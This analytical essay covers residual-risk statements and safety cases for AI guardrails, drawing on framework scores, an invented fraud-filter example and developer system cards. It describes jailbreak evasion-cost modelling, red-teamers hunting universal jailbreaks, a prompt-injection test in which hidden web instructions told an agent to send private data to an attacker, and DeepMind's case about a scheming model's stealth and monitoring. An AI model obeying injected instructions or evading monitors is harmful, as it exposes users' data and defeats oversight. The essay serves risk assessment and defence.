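California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The possible fines give developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise little. A commitment to at least 95% recall on biological-weapons requests, for example, would be much easier to enforce than a commitment to "appropriate safeguards".

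New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety protocols and incident reports from large developers. Neither law appears to require miss rates by hazard class or to set an acceptable level of residual risk.

### Do developers show that the remaining risk is tolerable?

Legislators increasingly rely on companies' own frameworks, so the contents of those frameworks matter. Stelling and colleagues at the AI-risk organisation SaferAI scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria. On each criterion, 0% meant the framework didn't mention the practice and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

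The criteria closest to residual risk produced some of the lowest scores:

| What the framework should do | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Define a risk tolerance | Meta, 22% | OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%; almost all others below 10% |
| Express the tolerance as probability and severity | 10% | No company did this |
| Set numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | 10% | No company gave a measurable threshold |
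| Prove that those safeguards meet their thresholds | 25% | No company provided proof |
| Justify that its thresholds keep residual risk below its tolerance | Google DeepMind, 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25%; six companies at 10% or below |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Without an acceptable probability, a company can't show that its residual risk is within its tolerance or work out what recall its filters need. Stelling and colleagues suggest a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of the kind of threshold they were looking for.

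Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it connected its security levels to specific threats, such as the theft of a model that could speed up further AI development. Even this score is weak evidence about guardrails, because the reasoning behind it concerns who can steal the model and doesn't show how often a filter misses a dangerous request.

The frameworks are also vague about who accepts the risk. Microsoft scored highest on risk ownership, at 75%, because it delegates authority to designated senior executives. Nine of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for accepting residual risks. A board committee can review its decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind's previous framework named three internal councils, but the version Stelling and colleagues scored refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider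 can't tell who has the authority to accept the risk.

These scores measure documents, so a company with careful internal practices but a framework with little detail would do badly. They also involve judgement. Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, had proposed with others the risk management framework that the criteria come from, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A reader who thinks that standard premature could reasonably discount the low overall scores, but the missing probabilities and thresholds are harder to dismiss because anyone can check the frameworks for them.

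Some frameworks have also changed. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The new version removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, and the company published its reasons at length.

### Tolerances that depend on competitors

Several of the frameworks measure risk partly against what other companies do. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic itself would then add little to the risk. OpenAI had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in its latest framework. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

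A sensible argument for such clauses is that a stricter filter may inconvenience honest users and prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argues that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

Standards can fall together when companies set their limits relative to each other. Suppose two companies each allow their miss rate to be one percentage point worse than the other's. If they start at 5% and 6%, the first can relax to 7%, which lets the second relax to 8%. After five changes each, they miss 15% and 16% without either having broken its rule. Total harm has grown even though each step added little. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate to prevent this.

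A competitor's weak filter also doesn't make a company's misses harmless, since some attackers will use whichever model they already have. A residual-risk statement should therefore give the absolute miss rate and estimated harm first. If the risk owner accepted the risk because of what competitors do, the entry should name the competitor, give the evidence about its safeguards and expire if those safeguards improve.

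## How does the statement support a safety case?

The fraud entry records who accepted the risk and the figures behind the decision, but not why those figures justify it. A safety case supplies that reasoning. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since taken them up.

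### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a case as made up of claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment. The argument connects them in steps that lead to a single top claim. Each step uses narrower claims or evidence to support a broader claim.

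For the invented guardrail, the count "213 of 300 test cases caught" is evidence for the claim "The guardrail blocks about 71% of customers' fraudulent requests", but doesn't establish it alone. The safety case also needs an argument that the test cases resemble customers' requests, that the labels are right and that the deployed filter uses the tested threshold. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for putting evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without this kind of argument to connect them.

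A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. Some defeaters contradict the claim. For example, one missed scam contradicts "the guardrail catches every scam". Others only remove the reason to believe the claim. If the company had trained its guardrail on the 300 test cases, recall on new messages might still be 71%, but the test would no longer be evidence for that figure.

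### Two uses for one entry

An entry in a residual-risk statement provides evidence for a claim about one hazard. The same entry also contains defeaters that the argument has to answer:

| Part of the fraud entry (invented data) | What it supports | Defeater it raises |
|---|---|---|
| 213 of 300 cases caught | The guardrail blocks most ordinary English fraud requests | 87 cases passed |
| Single English messages, no attempt to evade | The result applies to similar messages | Fraudsters also use other languages and reword blocked requests |
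| 39 of 90 fake invoices and bank notices caught | Nothing beyond the count itself | The scams that pass may cost victims more than average |
| Refusal training and account suspension, effect not measured | Other controls exist | They may stop none of the missed messages |

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Testers should therefore write the entry first, so that the safety-case writers have to answer defeaters they didn't choose. A coverage status of "not covered" defeats any claim that the guardrail controls the hazard, and "covered but untested" leaves such a claim without evidence.

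Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb that applies to a "no miss found" result. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failing. By the same reasoning, the biological-weapons test, which found no misses, supports only about an even chance that the guardrail will catch all of the next 60 requests like those in the test.

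Engineers of conventional systems can conclude more from the same test results because they also examine the design. If that examination makes them 95% confident that there are no faults, then after *n* hours without failure, another 10*n* are likely. Nobody can examine a neural classifier thoroughly enough to justify that confidence, so the same test record is weaker evidence for a guardrail than for a simple, well-understood program.

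### An argument for the fraud class

The invented company cannot support the claim that "fraud is prevented", because its own test recorded 87 misses and one would have been enough to disprove the claim. It would still be false at 99% recall.

The test supports a narrower claim, that version 3.2 at a threshold of 0.5 blocks at least 65% of single English messages asking for help with fraud when the sender isn't trying to evade it. The 95% interval for the block rate starts at about 66%, just above the claimed figure. Each qualification in the claim comes from a field in the entry, and removing one would bring back a defeater.

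This is still a claim about a filter, and it doesn't establish that the product is acceptably safe. Suppose the board limits expected losses from missed fraud to $25,000 a month. The company could then argue that losses will stay below the limit until the entry expires on 31 March 2027:

| Supporting claim (invented data) | Evidence | Open defeater |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 fraudulent messages arrive each month | Audits | The true number could be 10,000 |
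| The guardrail misses about 29% of them | 300 English test cases | Nobody has tested other languages or attempts to evade |
| Each missed message leads to about $14 of losses on average | Mostly guesses | Nobody has asked banks or victims |

Together these give expected losses of about $21,000, so 71% recall can support the claim, though only by a small margin. Losses would reach $25,000 if recall fell to about 66%, the lower bound of the test's confidence interval. If a fifth of the fraud is in other languages and the guardrail catches only 20% of it, losses rise to about $28,000 and the claim is false.

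The company could repair the argument by limiting the claim to English messages, but the safety case would then not cover people who use the system in other languages or are harmed by messages in them. It would be better to test those languages and add a control for any that the guardrail handles badly.

The loss per message is the weakest part. If it is $18 instead of $14, the claim fails even with perfect knowledge of recall. Until the loss estimate due on 1 December arrives, the company can honestly claim only that losses are below the limit if its guesses about harm are right.

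### A worked safety case for misuse

For severe misuse, a safety case also has to account for people who keep trying to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. Because the model has this capability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, T.

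Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps a novice would need help with. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil as many as they can. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give with no safeguards).

Each red-teamer's results form an evasion-cost curve, which plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. If a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours of searching, the curve stays near zero until then and rises steeply afterward, because every later request takes almost no extra time. The developer adds time for the accounts an attacker would lose to bans, then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period tested.

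The uplift model turns the combined curve into a risk. It starts from two estimates: how likely a novice is to succeed after investing a given amount of time, and how much time novices are willing to invest. For any version of the assistant,

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how the time invested varies between novices. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

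Safeguards change p(t) by making each level of progress take longer. If a novice makes Q requests per unit of time and needs E(r) of extra time to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In an example with invented numbers, a novice using an unguarded assistant makes 30 requests a week and has a 2% chance of success after ten weeks, or 300 requests. Evading the safeguards for those 300 requests would add 15 weeks, so the novice would need 25 weeks to reach the same 2% chance. If 20% of novices would persist for ten weeks but only 2% for 25, the safeguards cut the number who reach that chance by 90%.

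Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without any AI assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which appears to be a slip.)

Unlike a recall figure, the model shows a risk owner whether the effort of evading the safeguards would put most attackers off. However, only one input to the model comes mainly from testing the safeguards:

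| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team results, adjusted for bans and extrapolated |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant; requests made per unit of time | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Attempts a year; damage per success; time novices will invest; chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Whether the test requests represent real ones | Expert judgement |

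Experts also have to judge whether the model's assumptions are conservative enough. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, but an assistant that makes attacks easier could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make all of them conservative. They also warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and needless burdens on AI companies.

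### Claims C0 to C3 and the one-month rule

The example organises all this under a top claim, C0, and three claims that support it:

- C0: the assistant doesn't increase a given class of risk above T.
- C1: the only way it could do so is by helping novices along one identified pathway.
- C2: while the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, risk through that pathway stays below T.
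- C3: the safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

C2 takes the most work to support. The developer must show that its evaluations put a cautious upper bound on risk one month ahead, that the current bound is below T, and that the developer can correct a problem within a month. Red-teamers therefore keep searching for jailbreaks after release, and they may buy them on black markets as an attacker would. If the forecast risk rises too high, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access.

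Clymer and colleagues checked the month against a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, annual risk crossed T three months after the jailbreak, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. They assumed that the jailbreak wouldn't change how many people try. A widely publicised jailbreak would probably lead more people to try, which would shorten the three months.

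The summary of the case and the full version start the rule's month at different points. In the summary, it begins when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold. In the full version, it begins when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, which would allow the risk to be too high for up to a month. A company that copies the rule should use the earlier starting point.

The method suits slow harms that take many requests. Clymer and colleagues say the method is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Fraud is a difficult case because a single convincing letter may be enough and the money can be gone the same day. The invented company can use the continuous testing, but a month would be far too long to leave a new fraud jailbreak unfixed.

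### What outside reviewers found in DeepMind's case

Unlike the hypothetical Clymer example, Google DeepMind's safety case concerns a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claims that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind then uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

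*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses two accidents to dispute the first half. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 a bad software release made the trading firm Knight Capital send out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Both changes got past ordinary controls without any stealth.

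The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents show that one accepted change can do enormous damage, which weakens DeepMind's claim. But both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a model could plant such a change deliberately.

On the second half, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Similarly, the invented company's results on its 300 test messages may not hold for the messages its customers send.

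The reviewers' finding on residual risk is the most relevant to a residual-risk statement. DeepMind had listed several defeaters of its own argument but said that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but found no estimate of those risks or explanation of why they were acceptable. In their view, nobody can accept the residual risk while defeaters remain unmitigated. A doubt may remain in a finished case only if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk it poses.

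By that standard, the entry "not tested in other languages" is inadequate. "Up to 800 more misses a month if recall in other languages is 20%; accepted until 1 December, when test results are due" would be adequate if the company could defend the 20%. This rule is demanding when a statement has dozens of gaps, but the risk owner can't accept the risk from a gap without an estimate of its size.

The review has limits, though the estimates are still missing from the published case. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may hold estimates it didn't publish. They applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it as research. Robin Bloomfield, who took part in the review, helped to develop its method, so the review's favourable account of that method isn't independent.

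### The whole life of a system

The reviewers also objected to relying on tests of the finished product without evidence about the organisation that built it. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues made a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general. They argue that most of these cases conclude a system is safe to release because the developer found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. The safety argument for an aircraft engine, by contrast, draws on engineering decisions made throughout its development as well as on tests.

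In their example, arguments about dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive behaviour cover development, deployment and the period after deployment. The evidence could range from what the developer removed from the training data to how it retires the model. They also criticise proposals to write a separate safety case for each stage of training, since a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

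They are partly criticizing a 2024 framework by Clymer and other co-authors, which tied each case to a "deployment window". The 2025 misuse example covers the period after release better, because testing never stops. But it still starts with a finished model and finished safeguards, and includes little about how either was developed.

The invented fraud entry has the same gap. It records that the guardrail caught only 39 of 90 fake invoices and bank notices, but not why. Perhaps the training data contained few of them, or labellers mistook them for ordinary business letters. If labellers made that mistake in training, they may have made it in the test too, which would make the true recall even lower. The entry also omits risks late in the guardrail's life, when a bank might keep running version 3.2 after the company has stopped updating it against new scams.

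A careful development record would help with both problems. It would help less with a classifier than with an engine, because engineers can't predict from the training data and design which messages a classifier will miss. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that AI components need simpler, better-understood systems around them. For the fraud class, a rule that new accounts can't produce invoices with bank details would be easier to argue for than any recall figure.

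### Do safety cases encourage people to confirm what they already believe?

A team arguing that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues report two versions of this objection to safety cases. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer may stop testing once it has one compelling case.

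Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms describe safety cases done badly, which they call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. Done properly, a safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development and continuing to evaluate the system until it is retired. This is a fair account of what a safety case should be, but it doesn't explain how a company under pressure to release would avoid paper safety.

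*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests having outsiders try to show that the system is unsafe. The reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against the parts of the safety case that DeepMind relied on most. They also advise reviewers to estimate the remaining risk before reading the developer's estimate. This review took three months, and a developer in a hurry may not wait that long.

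OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would have the company's own staff provide some of this opposition. It proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier run continues in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of staff must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run.

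The proposal also calls for monitoring with high recall, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives no figure. The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

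A dissenting report is a good remedy for honest overconfidence but a weaker one for commercial pressure, since the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for the company. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects on these grounds even to cases that outside auditors check. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors will have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue. Companies would then, in Westover's view, carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

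This objection is strong for catastrophic risks, where most of the inputs are expert guesses. It is weaker for the fraud class, because the company can measure many misses and eventually compare its loss estimate with reports from banks. In both cases, if the company writes down a failure condition beforehand, such as fraud recall below 66%, a later bad result is harder to explain away.

### When an entry expires

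A safety case also goes wrong when its evidence gets old. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that predicting from past tests assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that software updates or a changing environment can break this assumption. Some changes void a whole entry, but most void particular fields:

| Change | What it voids in the fraud entry | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New assistant model | The chance that a miss leads to harm; any measured effect of refusal training | The input guardrail's recall |
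| New guardrail version or threshold | Recall, false positives, known weak spots, and suspension rates that depend on flags | The definition; audited fraud volume |
| New policy or definition | Recall and fraud volume | Test messages, once someone has relabelled them |
| New language | Any claim that covers its speakers | Recall in tested languages |
| Change in traffic | Fraud volume, estimated harm, and overall recall if the mix of scams changes | Recall on each kind of scam |
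| New attack | Claims about people who try to evade the filter | Recall on ordinary messages |
| Incident | Whatever the investigation shows to be wrong; until then, the harm estimate | Fields unrelated to the cause |

Suppose the company replaces its assistant but keeps the same guardrail. The old assistant gave useful help with half of the fraudulent requests that passed the filter, and the new one helps with 80%. Recall is still 71%, but expected losses rise by 60%, to about $34,000 a month. The claim that losses stay below $25,000 is now false, even though the recall field has not changed.

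The company's original entry wouldn't have expired after this change, because its expiry conditions covered changes to the guardrail, threshold, definition and intended use, but not to the assistant. Its traffic trigger was also too high, at 10,000 fraudulent messages a month, since losses would pass the board's limit at about 6,000. Nobody could have noticed this second problem until the company connected the entry to a claim that included a limit.

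When a trigger occurs, the company should mark the affected evidence as out of date and trace the argument up to every claim that relied on it. For example, a new guardrail version returns the fraud class to "covered but untested". The claim about the miss rate has no current evidence, so the claim about losses is open again. The head of consumer safety's acceptance also lapses, because it depended on the old figures. Until new results arrive, the company can restore the old version, restrict the assistant or ask for a short, explicit acceptance of the unknown risk.

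A company that updates its guardrail every day could keep the 300 fraud cases out of the training data, rerun them automatically after each update, and reopen the claim if the guardrail catches fewer than 198 of them (66%). Testers should also add new scams regularly.

An incident should reopen a claim in the safety case, but it need not always take the product out of service. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how airlines report and investigate every incident, because a minor failure may be a precursor to a disaster. They cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. Regulators ground a fleet only in extreme cases, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Learning from failures in this way would be reasonable for fraud, but it is unacceptable for biological weapons, where the first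 failure could be irreversible. For that hazard, a jailbreak found by a tester should count as an incident.

卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines require a plan to pause all related training runs when a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate a safety case. Acting on that possibility matters because waiting for proof could leave the flaw open throughout the investigation.

Someone also has to watch for each trigger. If nobody at the invented company counts messages by language, a rise in Spanish traffic won't prompt a review. The review at the fixed expiry date of 31 March would catch the change, though possibly months late.

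## What do developers disclose, and how much should be public?

If the invented company published its fraud entry, customers would learn that the guardrail misses 29% of English-language fraud and that nobody has tested it in Spanish. Real developers disclose information like this mainly in system cards, which they publish around a product's launch to report on its tests and safeguards. These cards contain many numbers, but most describe how often the model itself refuses harmful requests rather than how many the filters around it catch.

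### ChatGPT agent, an early example

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as if it could and added two filters. A fast topic filter checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor, a language model that reasons about each case, checks whether the agent's response is safe to show.

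| Filter | What it should detect | Recall | Precision | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Anything related to biology | 0.960 | 0.737 | Samples that resemble real traffic, with synthetic labels |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous help, among biology conversations | 0.838 | 0.647 | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by biology experts |

The reasoning monitor checks only what the topic filter forwards, so a reader might multiply the two recalls (0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80) and estimate that the filters together miss about a fifth of dangerous biology content.

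That figure is only an illustration, and the true combined recall could be above or below 0.80. OpenAI measured the two recalls on different test sets. The topic filter's 0.960 applies to all biology, including homework about photosynthesis, but the calculation needs its recall on dangerous content, which could be higher if the requests are explicit or lower if people disguise them. The reasoning monitor's test included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its recall on ordinary dangerous requests is probably above 0.838. The filters also check user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers, so they have several chances to catch the same conversation.

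OpenAI does not give confidence intervals for these figures or the numbers of test cases needed to calculate them. A recall of 0.838 would have a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.90 if it came from 100 cases, but about 0.81 to 0.86 if it came from 1,000.

### What the agent's other safeguards cover

The filters matter only when the agent produces something dangerous. On prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-related doctorates, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time without help from the filters. OpenAI says its other safeguards are needed for the remaining 12.1%. If the filters caught 80% of those, about 2.4% of the prompts would still get a dangerous answer. But prompts that get past the model's training may also be more likely than others to get past the filters, and the published figures don't include the filters' recall on those prompts.

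OpenAI also bans accounts and may report users to the police. It expects someone would need weeks or months of persistent questioning to cause severe biological harm, which would give its staff time to notice. To test this, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but red-teamers attack a system intensively, and someone who asks a few careful questions a week might not be flagged.

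The part of the card most like a residual-risk statement is a list of five remaining risks:

- universal jailbreaks that nobody has found yet
- disagreements about which biology content is dangerous
- dangerous knowledge assembled from harmless-looking answers across several sessions
- blocked information that appears briefly while the agent is working
- misuse by customers who have special access

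OpenAI gives a reason for accepting each risk, but no estimate of its likelihood. The evidence for accepting the third is particularly weak. OpenAI cites a test in which people without a biology background took hour-long quizzes about producing two biological agents. Their average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI designed the test to detect a large effect and found none, but this doesn't rule out a smaller one. An hour-long quiz also can't measure what someone could work out over several weeks.

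The card contains less about filters for other hazards. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. In one test, these instructions told the agent to fetch private data and send it to an attacker. The agent resisted 67% of the attacks, compared with 75% for one version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. OpenAI says it has filters against prompt injection but gives no recall for them. A business customer can therefore see that the model fails to resist some attacks, but not how many of those the filters catch.

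### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The card's clearest results by hazard class are for the model without its production filters. OpenAI gave it a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and measured how often it refused to give unsafe help:

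| Hazard class | Astra refused | 95% interval | Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 95.6% to 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 96.8% to 99.5% | 10.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 92.5% to 96.8% | 21.6% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 96.9% to 99.5% | 48.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 88.4% to 94.4% | 59.0% |

The intervals make these results more useful than the ChatGPT agent figures, but the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had other models write the prompts specifically to defeat its older models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to train Astra, which reduces the chance that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks. The intervals don't cover types of attack that weren't in the test.

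OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the launch, promises to "be transparent about what risks remain". It includes the 91.5% figure but not the filters' recall. The figure is how often the model alone refuses prompts designed to get around its training. With the filters on, the product should block more of those prompts. A hurried reader might mistake the figure for the share of requests for help with cyberattacks that the finished product blocks.

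For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, OpenAI again uses a topic filter and a reasoning monitor. In higher-risk uses, it adds classifiers that check the model's internal activity for warning signs. It tests the topic filter and reasoning monitor together on difficult examples, which is better than multiplying results from separate tests. But these filters don't cover fraud or self-harm, so their results can't fill in the recall field for either class. A bank would learn that Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor, but not how many of those requests a filter would catch.

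An outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, provides some of the missing evidence on biology. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The 82.9% is well below the biology rates in the table, even though SecureBio tested a version with safeguards. The prompts were different, and SecureBio may have wanted refusals that OpenAI's policy doesn't require. The other 17.1% could therefore be failures, policy disagreements or both. A deployer would still learn more from SecureBio's result than from the model-only figures, because it includes the safeguards and the burden they place on honest users.

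OpenAI searched for new cyber jailbreaks and found some that got help with developing exploits. It says it has added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although they may have found less serious ones. OpenAI said its safeguards for GPT-5.6 were meant to make malicious use at scale harder. The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a reasonable measure of that, but a deployer also needs to know how often ordinary harmful requests get through.

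OpenAI is more specific about gaps in another safeguard, which checks whether Astra is acting outside the user's instructions. The safeguard doesn't run on one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, and on another it can't automatically pause some conversations. These two disclosures are useful because developers can easily check which interface their product uses. The safeguard can also miss harmful actions or intervene too late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

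The card also has a change log. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning that a test with no observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. A change log is helpful, but unlike an expiry condition, it doesn't commit OpenAI to reviewing its decision under particular conditions.

### Anthropic and open guard models

Anthropic's paper on constitutional classifiers reports how much effort red-teamers needed, but not the share of ordinary weapons requests that the classifiers miss. It is therefore more useful for a residual-risk statement's entry on resistance to evasion than for its recall field.

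Readers also need to know which traffic a filter covers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran contractor chats with its biological-weapons filters off, and a published recall figure wouldn't have revealed that.

Developers of open guard models can't state how much harm remains or name the person who accepts it, because both depend on the deployer. They can still define each hazard class, as Meta does for Llama Guard 4, and publish the number of cases caught in each class at a stated threshold. NVIDIA's card for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety gives accuracy and F1 for each benchmark instead. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports problems with translated prompts during development, but its public results show only how well the model separates safe from unsafe content.

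| Disclosure | Recall by hazard class | Interval | Test conditions | Known gaps | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology only, from two different tests | None | Described for each filter | Five remaining risks, without estimates | Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Model refusals for biology, violence and cyber; these filters cover only biology, chemistry and cyber | 95% for model refusals of jailbreaks | Described; jailbreak prompts aimed at older models | Interfaces with little or no misalignment monitoring; late or missed interventions | Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation; leadership decided |
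| Anthropic, constitutional classifiers | Weapons only; attacks found, not recall | No recall to attach one to | Queries, hours and definition of success | Outside experts got past the two-stage version | Outside the scope of a research paper |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 | None; accuracy and F1 by benchmark | No class recall to attach one to | Named benchmarks | F1 doesn't show which classes are weak | Left to the deployer |
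| *HaloGuard 1.0* | None; safe or unsafe only | No class recall to attach one to | Benchmarks, with a review of failures | Translation problems in development; other safeguards still needed | Left to the deployer |

None of these disclosures would let a bank fill in the recall field for fraud. They describe test conditions fairly well but give much less information about who accepted the risk and what would make them reconsider.

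### Who gains from publication?

Deployers need to know about gaps so they can add their own checks, and auditors need the same information to see whether the company has claimed too much. People outside the company, such as possible fraud victims, also have a good claim to know about a risk that someone else has accepted for them.

Fraudsters can use the information too. In the invented test, 57% of fake invoices and bank notices got past the guardrail, compared with 17% of other fraud. At these rates, about 850 fake invoices and bank notices and 600 other fraudulent messages pass each month. If the company published the difference and fraudsters switched 1,000 of their other messages to fake invoices, the number of missed messages would rise from about 1,450 to about 1,850 a month. To cancel out the increase, banks and other businesses would have to stop about 28% of the frauds based on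 missed invoices and notices, assuming every missed message does equal harm.

But keeping this gap secret might not help much. More than half of fake invoices already pass, so a fraudster would probably discover the weakness within a few attempts. Secrecy is more useful for a jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find, because publishing it would save the next attacker those 40 hours. Companies should therefore consider how much work each detail would save an attacker, which is very little for an overall recall of 71% but could be a lot for a list of missed messages.

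OpenAI's testing provides some evidence that inside information helps attackers. For work that led to ChatGPT agent's safeguards, OpenAI let Britain's AI Security Institute read the monitors' reasoning and its safety policy. Over four rounds of testing and repairs, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI says the extra information made weaknesses easier to find, although no one measured how many attacks the institute would have found without it. This is a good reason to give such material to trusted testers but keep it out of public reports.

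### The internal report and the public summary

OpenAI deals with this conflict by writing two documents. For both ChatGPT agent and Astra, it prepared an internal Safeguards Report for the people deciding whether to release the product, and published a summary of that report as the safeguards section of the system card. OpenAI says it withholds details unsuitable for publication, "such as information potentially useful to attackers".

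This is a sensible reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but "such as" allows for other reasons. A reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI left out a recall figure because it would help attackers, because it was embarrassing or because nobody measured it. Nor can the reader tell whether the strongest evidence for releasing the product is in the private part.

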